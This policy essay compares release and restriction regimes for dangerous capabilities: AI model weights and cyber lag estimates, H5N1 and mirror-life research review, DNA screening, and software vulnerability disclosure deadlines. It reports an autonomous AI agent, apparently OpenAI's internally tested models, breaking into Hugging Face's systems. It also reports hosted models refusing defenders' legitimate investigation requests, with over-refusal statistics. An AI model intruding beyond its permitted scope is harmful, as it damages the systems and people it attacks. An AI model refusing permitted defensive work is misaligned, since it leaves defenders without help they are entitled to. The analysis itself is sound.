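If *m* = 0.5 and *a* = 4, then on average defenders need two years to deploy and adversaries need three months to find a substitute. With a window of one year, the first factor is 0.5/4.5, or about 0.111, and the second is about 0.989, so the chance of success is about 11%.

Lengthening the window hardly helps, because even an endless one would succeed only about 11% of the time. Doubling the speed of deployment raises that to about 20%. With Commey's starting values, where defenders deploy in about five months on average, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time and a three-month window about 42%. A laboratory that announces a long window but doesn't help defenders deploy may therefore help them very little.

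The formula describes one representative deployment, but protecting one organization does nothing for another that never received access. It also leaves out patches that don't work and selected defenders who leak the model.

### Shares of assumptions

Commey compares the four policies by adding up their benefits and harms, including a one-time penalty for irreversible releases. Commey then varies 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations and finds the best policy for each. The table gives the results for Commey's main ranges and for a wider set.

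| Policy | Best policy in, main ranges | Best policy in, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are shares of combinations of assumptions. Commey does not interpret them as probabilities, and the 43.6% figure is not the chance that safeguarded open weights are the right choice. Nobody estimated the input ranges from data, and there is no reason to treat the combinations as equally likely. Narrowing the ranges lowers controlled access's share from 32.3% to 7.7%, with no new evidence about the world.

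Across the main ranges, controlled access comes out ahead in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. For adversary substitution, its share falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. The speed at which adversaries find a substitute therefore affects the result less than the amount of opportunistic misuse does, even though the argument that adversaries will get the capability anyway dominates much of the debate.

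Commey favors release by assuming throughout that open weights bring larger everyday benefits than controlled access, for reasons such as privacy and competition. The analysis varies the size of this advantage but never reverses it. As the advantage grows across the main ranges, the share for controlled access falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. Someone who doubts that open weights bring such benefits has reason to discount the headline shares to match that doubt.

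The model ranks policies by their effect on everyone, but a laboratory chooses the one that is best for itself. A company that sells hosted access earns subscriptions whether or not the restriction protects anybody, and one that publishes weights may gain customers while other people are harmed by misuse. Commey therefore finds reasons to expect both too much restriction and too much release.

### How far behind the substitutes are

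Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason through problems, along with six smaller versions. After that, no American laboratory could keep capable reasoning models from the public by withholding its own.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, estimates that open-weight substitutes lag closed models by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity. The lag was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model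 almost seven months older.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either closed Anthropic model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

Another substitute arrived within weeks. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in between. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. But Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialized processors, which means many people who can download K3 cannot run it.

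It is unclear whether the gap is still closing. In October 2026 Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, using a different measure. On a general index of ability, it found an average lag of four months since January 2026, having estimated about three months in October 2025. The measured gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers have less opportunity to train for.

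A lag between releases is not the same as Commey's *a*, because some adversaries may steal a model or buy access long before an open equivalent appears, and others may lack the hardware to run one. The lag also can't show whether *a* is greater than *d*, because published weights become available to attackers and defenders on the same day. They differ in how soon they can put the weights to use, which AISI did not measure. AISI also cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

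The lag gives a rough idea of how much time defenders have. Suppose a substitute arrives after exactly six months and adversaries can use it at once. Defenders who deploy in about five months on average then have a 71% chance of finishing first, and those who average two years have a 22% chance. If the substitute instead arrives at a random time averaging six months, as in Commey's model, the chances within a one-year window are about 55% and 18%. The speed of deployment affects these chances far more than whether the arrival time is fixed or random.

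The lag can also change, because the suppliers of substitutes can withhold too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. Abdullahi, in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, added that the company was delaying the weights while it finished its safety work. This partly supports Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to think about the whole field. A laboratory that assumes its competitors' releases are inevitable may help bring them about.

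### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's staff wanted to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, and first tried using leading AI models hosted by other companies. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards on those models blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

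The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running it locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. The substitute was good enough for the job, even though CAISI rated it significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

The incident is a clear case of a restriction obstructing a defender. It provides very little evidence about how quickly adversaries find substitutes, because the intruder did not need one. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing internally. One of them was unreleased, and withholding it from the public had not contained it. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through its trusted access program for defenders, but this would have been more useful before the attack.

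We cannot tell from one incident how often hosted models refuse such work or how much harm the refusals do. Hugging Face did not name the providers, and nobody ran the same investigation with and without the safeguards. Hugging Face also has engineers and hardware that most victims lack, so its quick switch to a substitute model may be unusual. The company said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

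Broader evidence on refusals comes from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, counting evasive answers as refusals. The open-weight model refused 6.6%, and one of the hosted models refused 19.5%, the highest rate of the three. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had authorization, against 11.6% of the rest, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. None of the requests came from real attackers, so all the refusals were false alarms, and the figures can't show how much misuse the same safeguards prevented.

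The intrusion nevertheless encouraged supporters of open release. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

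Under Commey's model, this disagreement depends on how quickly each side can use the weights. In one set of calculations, both sides receive them on the same day but need different lengths of time to prepare. With the other inputs at their starting values, immediate release beats a defender-first window only if defenders are ready sooner than sophisticated adversaries. If Papadatos is right about hospitals, they need the head start, but a window helps a hospital only if it or a company that maintains its software is among the selected defenders.

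## How life-science research is reviewed before publication

In 2012 American officials wanted to give public health workers the full details of two influenza papers while everyone else read shortened versions. They could not find a way to do this, partly because American policy divided research into open and classified, with no category for results that some people needed and others should not have. Both papers appeared in full.

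### Open unless classified

President Reagan issued the directive NSDD-189 in September 1985 in response to widespread concern that US efforts to keep sensitive technology from potential adversaries would also restrict basic science. The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Its stated policy is that such results stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government has to classify the work, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189)*.

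This makes publication the default and puts the burden on the government, which can meet it only by classifying the research. Classification suits a weapons laboratory where everyone has a clearance, but it works poorly for a finding about a virus that health officials in Vietnam or Egypt might need.

Journals adopted a rule of their own after someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and newsrooms in 2001. In February 2003 a group of editors and authors, including the editors of *Science* and *Nature*, published the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*. They accepted that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefit to society, in which case the authors should change the paper or the journal should not publish it. The group set no standard of proof, and an editor usually knows little about a paper's danger beyond what its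 authors and referees can explain. Editors and officials later gained another source of advice, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts whose recommendations are not binding.

### The H5N1 papers

The board's hardest case came in the fall of 2011 and involved two papers on H5N1. This bird flu had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Each paper described a modified virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. Until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, so the result was a serious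 warning, but it might also help someone make such a virus.

In December the board recommended that the journals publish the main findings but omit details that would let others repeat the work. Its members had heard from influenza and public health experts and judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits, according to *The NSABB Recommendations* (2012). Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that H5N1 researchers voluntarily paused their work from early 2012 until January 2013.

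The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting in February 2012 at which Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and clarified their results. It then advised full publication of both papers, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The two scientists revised their manuscripts, and the board met again in closed session on March 29 and 30. Its members questioned the authors, saw new data on how the virus was evolving in the field, and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications.

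In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), NSABB favored unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause a significant, near-term risk, or unless the possible misuse was so grave that no benefit could justify it. Someone who expected serious harm in ten years would have had trouble meeting the near-term requirement, which resembles Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case.

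The majority thought the revised papers would not enable near-term misuse, because the viruses in them did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They thought the data might help countries watch for dangerous strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information and would cooperate less.

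The six dissenters read Fouchier's revised manuscript and, unlike the majority, believed the modified viruses did spread between ferrets and seemed as harmful as the original strain, so the paper would enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted the benefits. Wild viruses might evolve differently, and health workers who concentrated on the laboratory mutations could miss more important ones. Existing surveillance was also too weak to spot a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

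The 18 experts had the manuscript and could question its author, but they still disagreed about what he had made. Votes like this usually divide people who weigh the same facts differently. This disagreement was about the facts themselves, so a better rule for weighing harms against benefits would not have settled it.

Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the health secretary accepted the NSABB's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had separately required him to get an export license.

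### Who supplied the evidence

One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research and arranged the meeting, that officials had planned the agenda to produce the result they got. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), from a news service published by Osterholm's own research center, describes his leaked letter. He wrote that the scientists who advised on how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same kind of work themselves, and that the decision would affect them. Nobody from front-line H5N1 surveillance had spoken, he added, and experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that the data would change little in affected countries without major new resources. He called the security briefing one of the most "useless"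 he had heard, partly because it ignored careless scientists who might copy the work without proper precautions.

CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, rejected the charge. She said she had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and found no comments from Osterholm, and that he had not suggested other experts to invite. She said the board's own members were experts who had discussed at length whether the papers would enable misuse, and that many had found the briefing helpful. She added that the board had not reconsidered its earlier advice, because it was judging different manuscripts.

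Her answers deal fairly well with the charge of bias, but less well with his complaint about evidence. The board's test put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to restrict the papers, but nobody was assigned to argue for restriction. The authors knew the most about the work, and they wanted to publish it. In a lawsuit, the side seeking restriction would have brought its own expert on how easily a stranger could repeat the experiments. The board had to rely on its members' knowledge and on witnesses from the field.

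Osterholm also reported that Fouchier had told the meeting about another finding that was not in the manuscript and would presumably need its own review. Osterholm asked how the board would treat a paper that went only slightly beyond this one. If reviewers judge each paper by what it adds to the one before, each addition may look small even though the total keeps growing.

### The missing channel

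The December advice had depended on a secure system for giving the omitted details to scientists and officials who legitimately needed them. According to CIDRAP, later discussions led to the conclusion that nobody could build one quickly, if at all. NSABB mentions complex questions, many of them legal. Somebody would have had to decide which laboratories in which countries qualified, and to stop the details from spreading further.

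This may explain part of the reversal without assuming bad faith. In December the choice was between full papers and shortened papers with a channel for sharing the omitted details with surveillance laboratories. By March the channel was no longer an option, so shortened papers would have kept the details from those laboratories too. Withholding the details would therefore have meant losing more of the benefit, even if the danger was the same.

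The board expected that scientists would very soon produce results too dangerous to publish widely but useful to some health officials. Members on both sides of the 12–6 vote wanted a channel for such results, and the board urged the government to build one quickly.

### From the paper to the grant

By the time a journal receives a manuscript, the authors, their colleagues and the referees already have the information. The board therefore argued that reviewers should look for dual-use problems early in a project. The government released its first policy for such reviews on March 29, 2012, the day the board met, according to the chronology in the National Academies' *Appendix B* (2013). The policy covered federally funded work with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. Most American rules since then have applied to funding.

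| Rule | Stage | Default |
|---|---|---|
| NSDD-189 (1985) | Publication | Publish, unless the government classifies the work |
| Editors' statement (2003) | Submission to a journal | Publish, unless the editor thinks the harm outweighs the benefit |
| Dual-use policy (2012) | Funded projects | Continue, with a plan to reduce the risk |
| Funding pause (2014–17) | Grants for work on three kinds of virus | Withhold funding, with exemptions |
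| Review framework (2017) | Before a grant | Withhold funding until a department-level review |
| Combined policy (2024) | Before and during a grant | Withhold until that review for the riskiest work; continue with a plan for the rest |
| Executive order (2025) | Before and during a grant | Suspend dangerous work until a new policy exists |
| High-risk research policy (2026) | Before and during a grant | Ban some work; withhold funding for borderline work until an outside review |

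The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It applied to gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger properties, if scientists expected the work to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. The framework that replaced it in 2017 put the burden of proof on applicants. A health department committee had to find that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would answer the same question equally well.

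Critics wanted to know more about how officials reached these decisions, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The rules also did not cover some work. When Boston University was criticized in 2022 for an experiment with a modified coronavirus, its officials said the rules did not apply because the study had no federal funding.

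The 2024 policy merged the rules for dual-use research with those for pathogens that scientists might make more likely to cause a pandemic. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy would send more studies to special review, though fewer than a proposal from the year before would have. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

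The federal policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research and write a replacement policy within a few months. By September the deadlines had passed without one, Reason (2025) reported, and there were signs that the NIH was still funding risky work on viruses. The replacement came in July 2026, so some researchers waited more than a year without a settled standard to meet. The wait probably had little option value, since a pause like this mostly led researchers to plan other projects.

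### The route a proposal takes in late 2026

The United States Government (2026) policy defines its seven banned categories by their outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, or bringing back an extinct one. Scientists must first decide whether their research could produce any of these outcomes and cause serious harm to society. The policy covers all biological agents rather than only those on a list. It defines "potential" without giving a numerical probability. Research has the potential for such an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if the outcome is "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

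If the answer may be yes, the scientist and a university committee of at least five experts analyze the risks and benefits. An agency that wants to fund the project then asks for a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. Both go to an independent national board, whose members will include biologists, doctors, and specialists in law enforcement and national security. Intelligence agencies can share information with them. The risk-reduction plan may change the experiments, tighten computer security, limit who enters the laboratory, or require the scientist to alert a journal before submitting a paper.

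The board should give its recommendation within 90 days if practicable, or 30 days in urgent cases such as a declared health emergency. The funding agency makes the decision. The policy has no rule for a divided board and provides no appeal process, and silence does not count as approval. Since no money arrives until the agency acts, the applicant has the burden of persuasion.

The ban covers research only if it could do serious harm to society, and under a footnote, reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against that harm. Applicants can't argue for an exception to the ban, but they can argue that it doesn't cover their project, using some of the same evidence. The drafting is also inconsistent, because the definition of a risk-reduction plan rules out using one to allow even "potential" dangerous research, which is what the board exists to review.

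Scientists face more serious penalties for wrongly labeling their work safe than for wrongly labeling it dangerous. If a scientist falsely or carelessly denies that a project is dangerous, the scientist or the university can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, and the national board may audit up to a quarter of denials each year. An overcautious applicant faces months of review. Universities will probably refer many projects that do not need review, leaving the board less time for those that do.

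The rules are much looser at the journal stage. Editors "could consider" a stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous research, and scientists must describe their precautions only if a journal asks. The 1985 default in favor of publication therefore still largely applies, though grant conditions that a researcher has accepted can limit what goes into the paper.

Not all of this was in place by late 2026. Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. Projects that the NIH paused in 2025 stay paused until it publishes its own requirements, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

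In ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), officials describe the policy as a single clear standard. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told reporters that it was meant to chill all research on infectious disease, according to 虎嗅网. Supporters and critics disagree partly about which mistake counts as a risk. When the president signed the 2025 order, the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, said the public could now refuse the risk of a laboratory leak. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology recommends spending on safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research".

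### How often reviews restrict anything

Journals have rarely restricted papers. A National Research Council committee reported in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) that the American Society for Microbiology's journals received about 14,000 manuscripts in 2002. About 300 dealt with pathogens or toxins on a federal list, and two of those received further review. In 2005 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed papers on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and supported publication. The H5N1 papers were the first for which the board recommended leaving anything out, and it changed its mind within four months.

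Funding reviews have stopped more work, especially when officials suspended whole categories. The 2014 pause initially halted 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten resume. The committee created in 2017 had considered only about three projects by 2022. In 2025 the NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, and some antibody research stopped too. 虎嗅网 reports the objection that tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. But resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes, and a strain that no drug could cure would be serious.

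A low rate of restriction is hard to interpret because it could mean that dangerous work is rare, that reviewers miss most of it, or that scientists avoid projects they expect to have trouble with. A high rate is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of the 40 paused projects would have caused harm. Reviewers could measure consistency, though not accuracy, by sending the same invented proposals to several committees and seeing how often they agree.

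### Guesses about risk and benefit

The best-known estimate of the danger concerned laboratory accidents. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such influenza work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the possible death toll to get an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that the risk for his own laboratory was less than once in 33 billion years.

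Even the low end of the estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby means one pandemic per 10,000 laboratory-years, over three million times as often as Fouchier's figure of one per 33 billion years. The estimates differ partly because Lipsitch and Inglesby started from past accidents across many laboratories, while Fouchier factored in his own laboratory's safeguards, including vaccinated staff. But multiplying small probabilities together gives an unreliable result if the safeguards might fail at the same time. Fouchier's figure is more than twice the age of the universe and probably leaves out some way for things to go wrong. The estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby may be too high for a very careful laboratory.

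The danger of publication is harder to estimate than the danger of a laboratory infection, because laboratories have records of past infections but nobody has records of people who read a paper and decided to misuse it. The board that reviewed the H5N1 papers had a classified briefing instead of a probability estimate, and its members disagreed about the quality of the briefing.

The benefits were also speculative. According to Osterholm, the board saw no data on whether the findings would help anyone design vaccines or drugs, and leading experts were skeptical. The majority wrote that its own ideas about surveillance needed more research. Both sides were therefore weighing a danger they could not estimate against a benefit nobody had demonstrated. In that situation, the decision depends largely on the default. NSABB began from a presumption of publication and had no clear proof of near-term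 harm. A board with the opposite presumption could have used the same evidence to withhold the paper.

### Mirror life

Reviewing a risky capability before anyone can build it avoids some of these difficulties. Most biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (December 2024), Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defenses of people, animals and plants, and have few natural predators. Nobody could yet make mirror bacteria, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They concluded that funders should not support attempts to make them, and that nobody should make them "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

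This makes withholding the default and requires strong proof to overturn it. Withholding this early also sacrifices fairly little, because no company sells a mirror organism, no patient depends on one, and no finished paper is awaiting publication. Some of the authors had hoped to create mirror cells. They did not call for restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, since it may lead to longer-lasting drugs and does not require a living organism.

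It is less clear how anyone could meet the standard. Scientists can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but the most direct evidence about a mirror bacterium would come from making one, which the default forbids. The default's proponents would presumably accept that, because they saw small benefits and a possible catastrophe. The more practical disagreement is over where research should stop. A method for making complicated mirror molecules could be useful in medicine but also make a whole mirror organism easier to create, so a ban on only the final step may come too late.

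The United States' 2026 policy bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to its first category of dangerous research. According to 虎嗅网, no government had passed a law against the research, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

### Managed access to sensitive data

Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues on a Microsoft-led team, reported that AI programs could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often failed to recognize them. The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. Before publishing, they helped the software's makers prepare a patch. After the patch, the software caught on average about 97% of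 the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to keep their function.

The paper describes the problem and the repair but leaves out the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds that material and sorts it into tiers by how much harm it could do. Scientists who want it must show who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Biosecurity experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. IBBIS can relax the restrictions if the material later becomes harmless.

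The default is therefore to publish the finding and withhold the details. NSABB had the same plan in 2011, but conditions were easier this time. Only a few screening companies, which the researchers already knew, had the greatest need for the details, whereas the H5N1 data might have been useful to health ministries across the world. A nonprofit could hold the material, so no government had to decide which foreign scientists to trust. Defenders could also use their head start to apply the patch.

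Reviewers have to judge applicants partly by their affiliations, so an independent scientist in a poor country may find it harder to get approved than a less careful scientist at a famous university. Dishonest applicants can get approved, and a skilled outsider might reproduce the omitted work without applying. IBBIS could learn a lot from publishing how many requests it refuses and why.

The patch protects people only where suppliers screen their orders. A White House policy issued on November 5, 2026 requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the DNA sequence. A government institute will test the screening software by trying to get around it. The rules take full effect in October 2027, but buyers without federal funding can still use suppliers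 that don't screen, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out.

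## How vulnerability disclosure puts a deadline on secrecy

The nonprofit that holds the protein-design data has no deadline for releasing them. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually sets a date for publishing the details. Until then the finder keeps them secret, and the software's maker, or vendor, doesn't have to justify the secrecy. Once the date arrives, the finder publishes by default, and anyone who wants more time has the burden of proving there is a good reason to wait.

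### How the deadline came about

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) was founded at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. At first, it passed reports of security flaws to vendors and generally published nothing until a fix was ready. Many researchers thought this let vendors ignore flaws for years. In 1993, critics started Bugtraq, a mailing list for publishing flaws in detail, which became the center of the full-disclosure movement. Members argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already, and that vendors acted only when publicity forced them to.

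CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would publish flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. Alan Paller, a security trainer, objected that criminals didn't need 45 days, though he conceded to *Government Technology* that CERT/CC could hardly please both sides. The compromise also gave people who found flaws a reason to cooperate. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, people who have no responsible way to disclose a flaw often feel they must go public to force a fix.

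Google had a similar experience. For more than a decade, its researchers let vendors choose when to publish flaws. Project Zero, the company's team for finding serious flaws in widely used software, reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team adopted a 90-day disclosure deadline.

### How the clock runs

Someone who finds a flaw can report it directly to the vendor or ask CERT/CC to coordinate. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that staff check the report and decide whether to take the case. They may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or they lack time. If they accept, they contact the vendor and plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt to reach it, so a vendor can't delay publication by failing to answer.

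The vendor can ask for a different date, but CERT/CC decides. It may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. A vendor that disputes the assessment can have its own statement published too.

Project Zero gave vendors less room to negotiate. Under its terms from 2021 to November 2026, it published at 90 days if there was no patch. If the vendor released a patch in time, the team waited another 30 days so users could install it. A vendor that promised a fix within 14 days of the deadline could get a grace period. Google granted other extensions in 10 of 2,103 cases, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

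By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the team's 2,131 reported flaws under deadline. Of the flaws reported since the grace period began in 2015, they fixed about 85% within 90 days and another 12% in the next two weeks. The large number of fixes in those two weeks suggests that vendors were working to the deadline.

Project Zero added an earlier step in 2025. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would name the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, without technical details. The notice was meant to help companies that build on other companies' components. A chip maker's patch protects nobody until phone makers put it into their own updates, and from the notice they know that a patch should be coming. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, expected more pressure on vendors but also possible panic,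 and pointed out that Google is not neutral. Project Zero thinks attackers gain nothing useful from knowing that a large program has an unspecified flaw. That is less certain now that an attacker can set an AI model to search the named product.

CERT/CC and Project Zero also disagree about whether to warn selected defenders before publication. CERT/CC may tell trusted experts and operators of critical infrastructure early. Project Zero refuses requests for early access by default because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include.

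### The best length for a deadline

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modeled the choice of deadline in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). A coordinator acting in the public interest sets the deadline, and a vendor then chooses when to patch. A faster patch costs the vendor more but shortens users' exposure. Because the vendor bears only part of its users' losses, it typically patches later than would be best overall. The coordinator can correct this by setting a shorter deadline, because publishing the vulnerability raises users' losses and the vendor bears part of the increase.

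A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose patching in *t* days costs the vendor *K*/*t*. Users lose *L* a day once the flaw is public, and a fraction *q* of that while it is secret, because some attackers may already know about it. The vendor bears a share *s* of the losses. With no deadline, its total cost is

K/t + sqLt,

which is lowest at *t* = √(K/(sqL)). The best time for the vendor and its users together is √(K/(qL)), which is shorter because *s* is less than 1.

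Let *s* be 1/4 and *q* be 1/9, and suppose the best patch time is 90 days. Without a deadline, the vendor takes 180 days. With a 90-day deadline, it patches on day 90, because each day after publication costs it nine times as much as a day of secrecy. But even if the flaw were public from the start, this vendor would take √(K/(sL)), or 60 days. A 30-day deadline would therefore not produce a patch any sooner than a 60-day one, and it would leave users with a public, unpatched flaw for 30 days.

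If attackers become more likely to know about secret flaws and *q* rises to 4/9, the best patch time falls to 45 days. The vendor still won't patch in under 60 days, so the best deadline is 60. Getting a patch sooner requires making patches cheaper or making the vendor bear more of the losses. If *K* fell to a quarter of its old value, the vendor would patch in as little as 30 days.

Arora and his coauthors also found that more time does not always produce a better patch, and that the deadline can be shorter if some users have workarounds. Commey notes that a defender-first window has the same structure, except that the time is for defenders to deploy protection rather than for a vendor to write a patch.

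### Whether publication speeds patches

Arora and Telang tested the model's main prediction with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). Using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus, they compared how fast vendors patched public flaws and ones that were still secret. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Open-source projects released patches faster than makers of closed software, and vendors patched severe flaws sooner than minor ones.

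The flaws that became public were not chosen at random, so part of the difference may come from the flaws themselves. Project Zero's own evidence supports the same conclusion but has no comparison group. One vendor responded 40% faster to the group's reports over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham found that fully disclosing flaws led to earlier attacks than more limited disclosure did, and that these attacks reached more of the target population. The total volume of attacks did not change. The effect was larger when many flaws were appearing at once, perhaps because attackers were taking advantage of overworked defenders.

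### How often two people find the same flaw

Secrecy protects users only until an attacker finds the same flaw. Two 2017 studies gave very different estimates of how often such rediscovery happens.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 flaws for which a private group had built working attacks. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. The average flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years.

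In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris analyzed more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, the Android operating system and other software. They estimated that 15% to 20% of the flaws were found independently by at least two parties within a year. For Android alone, the figure was 20% within 90 days.

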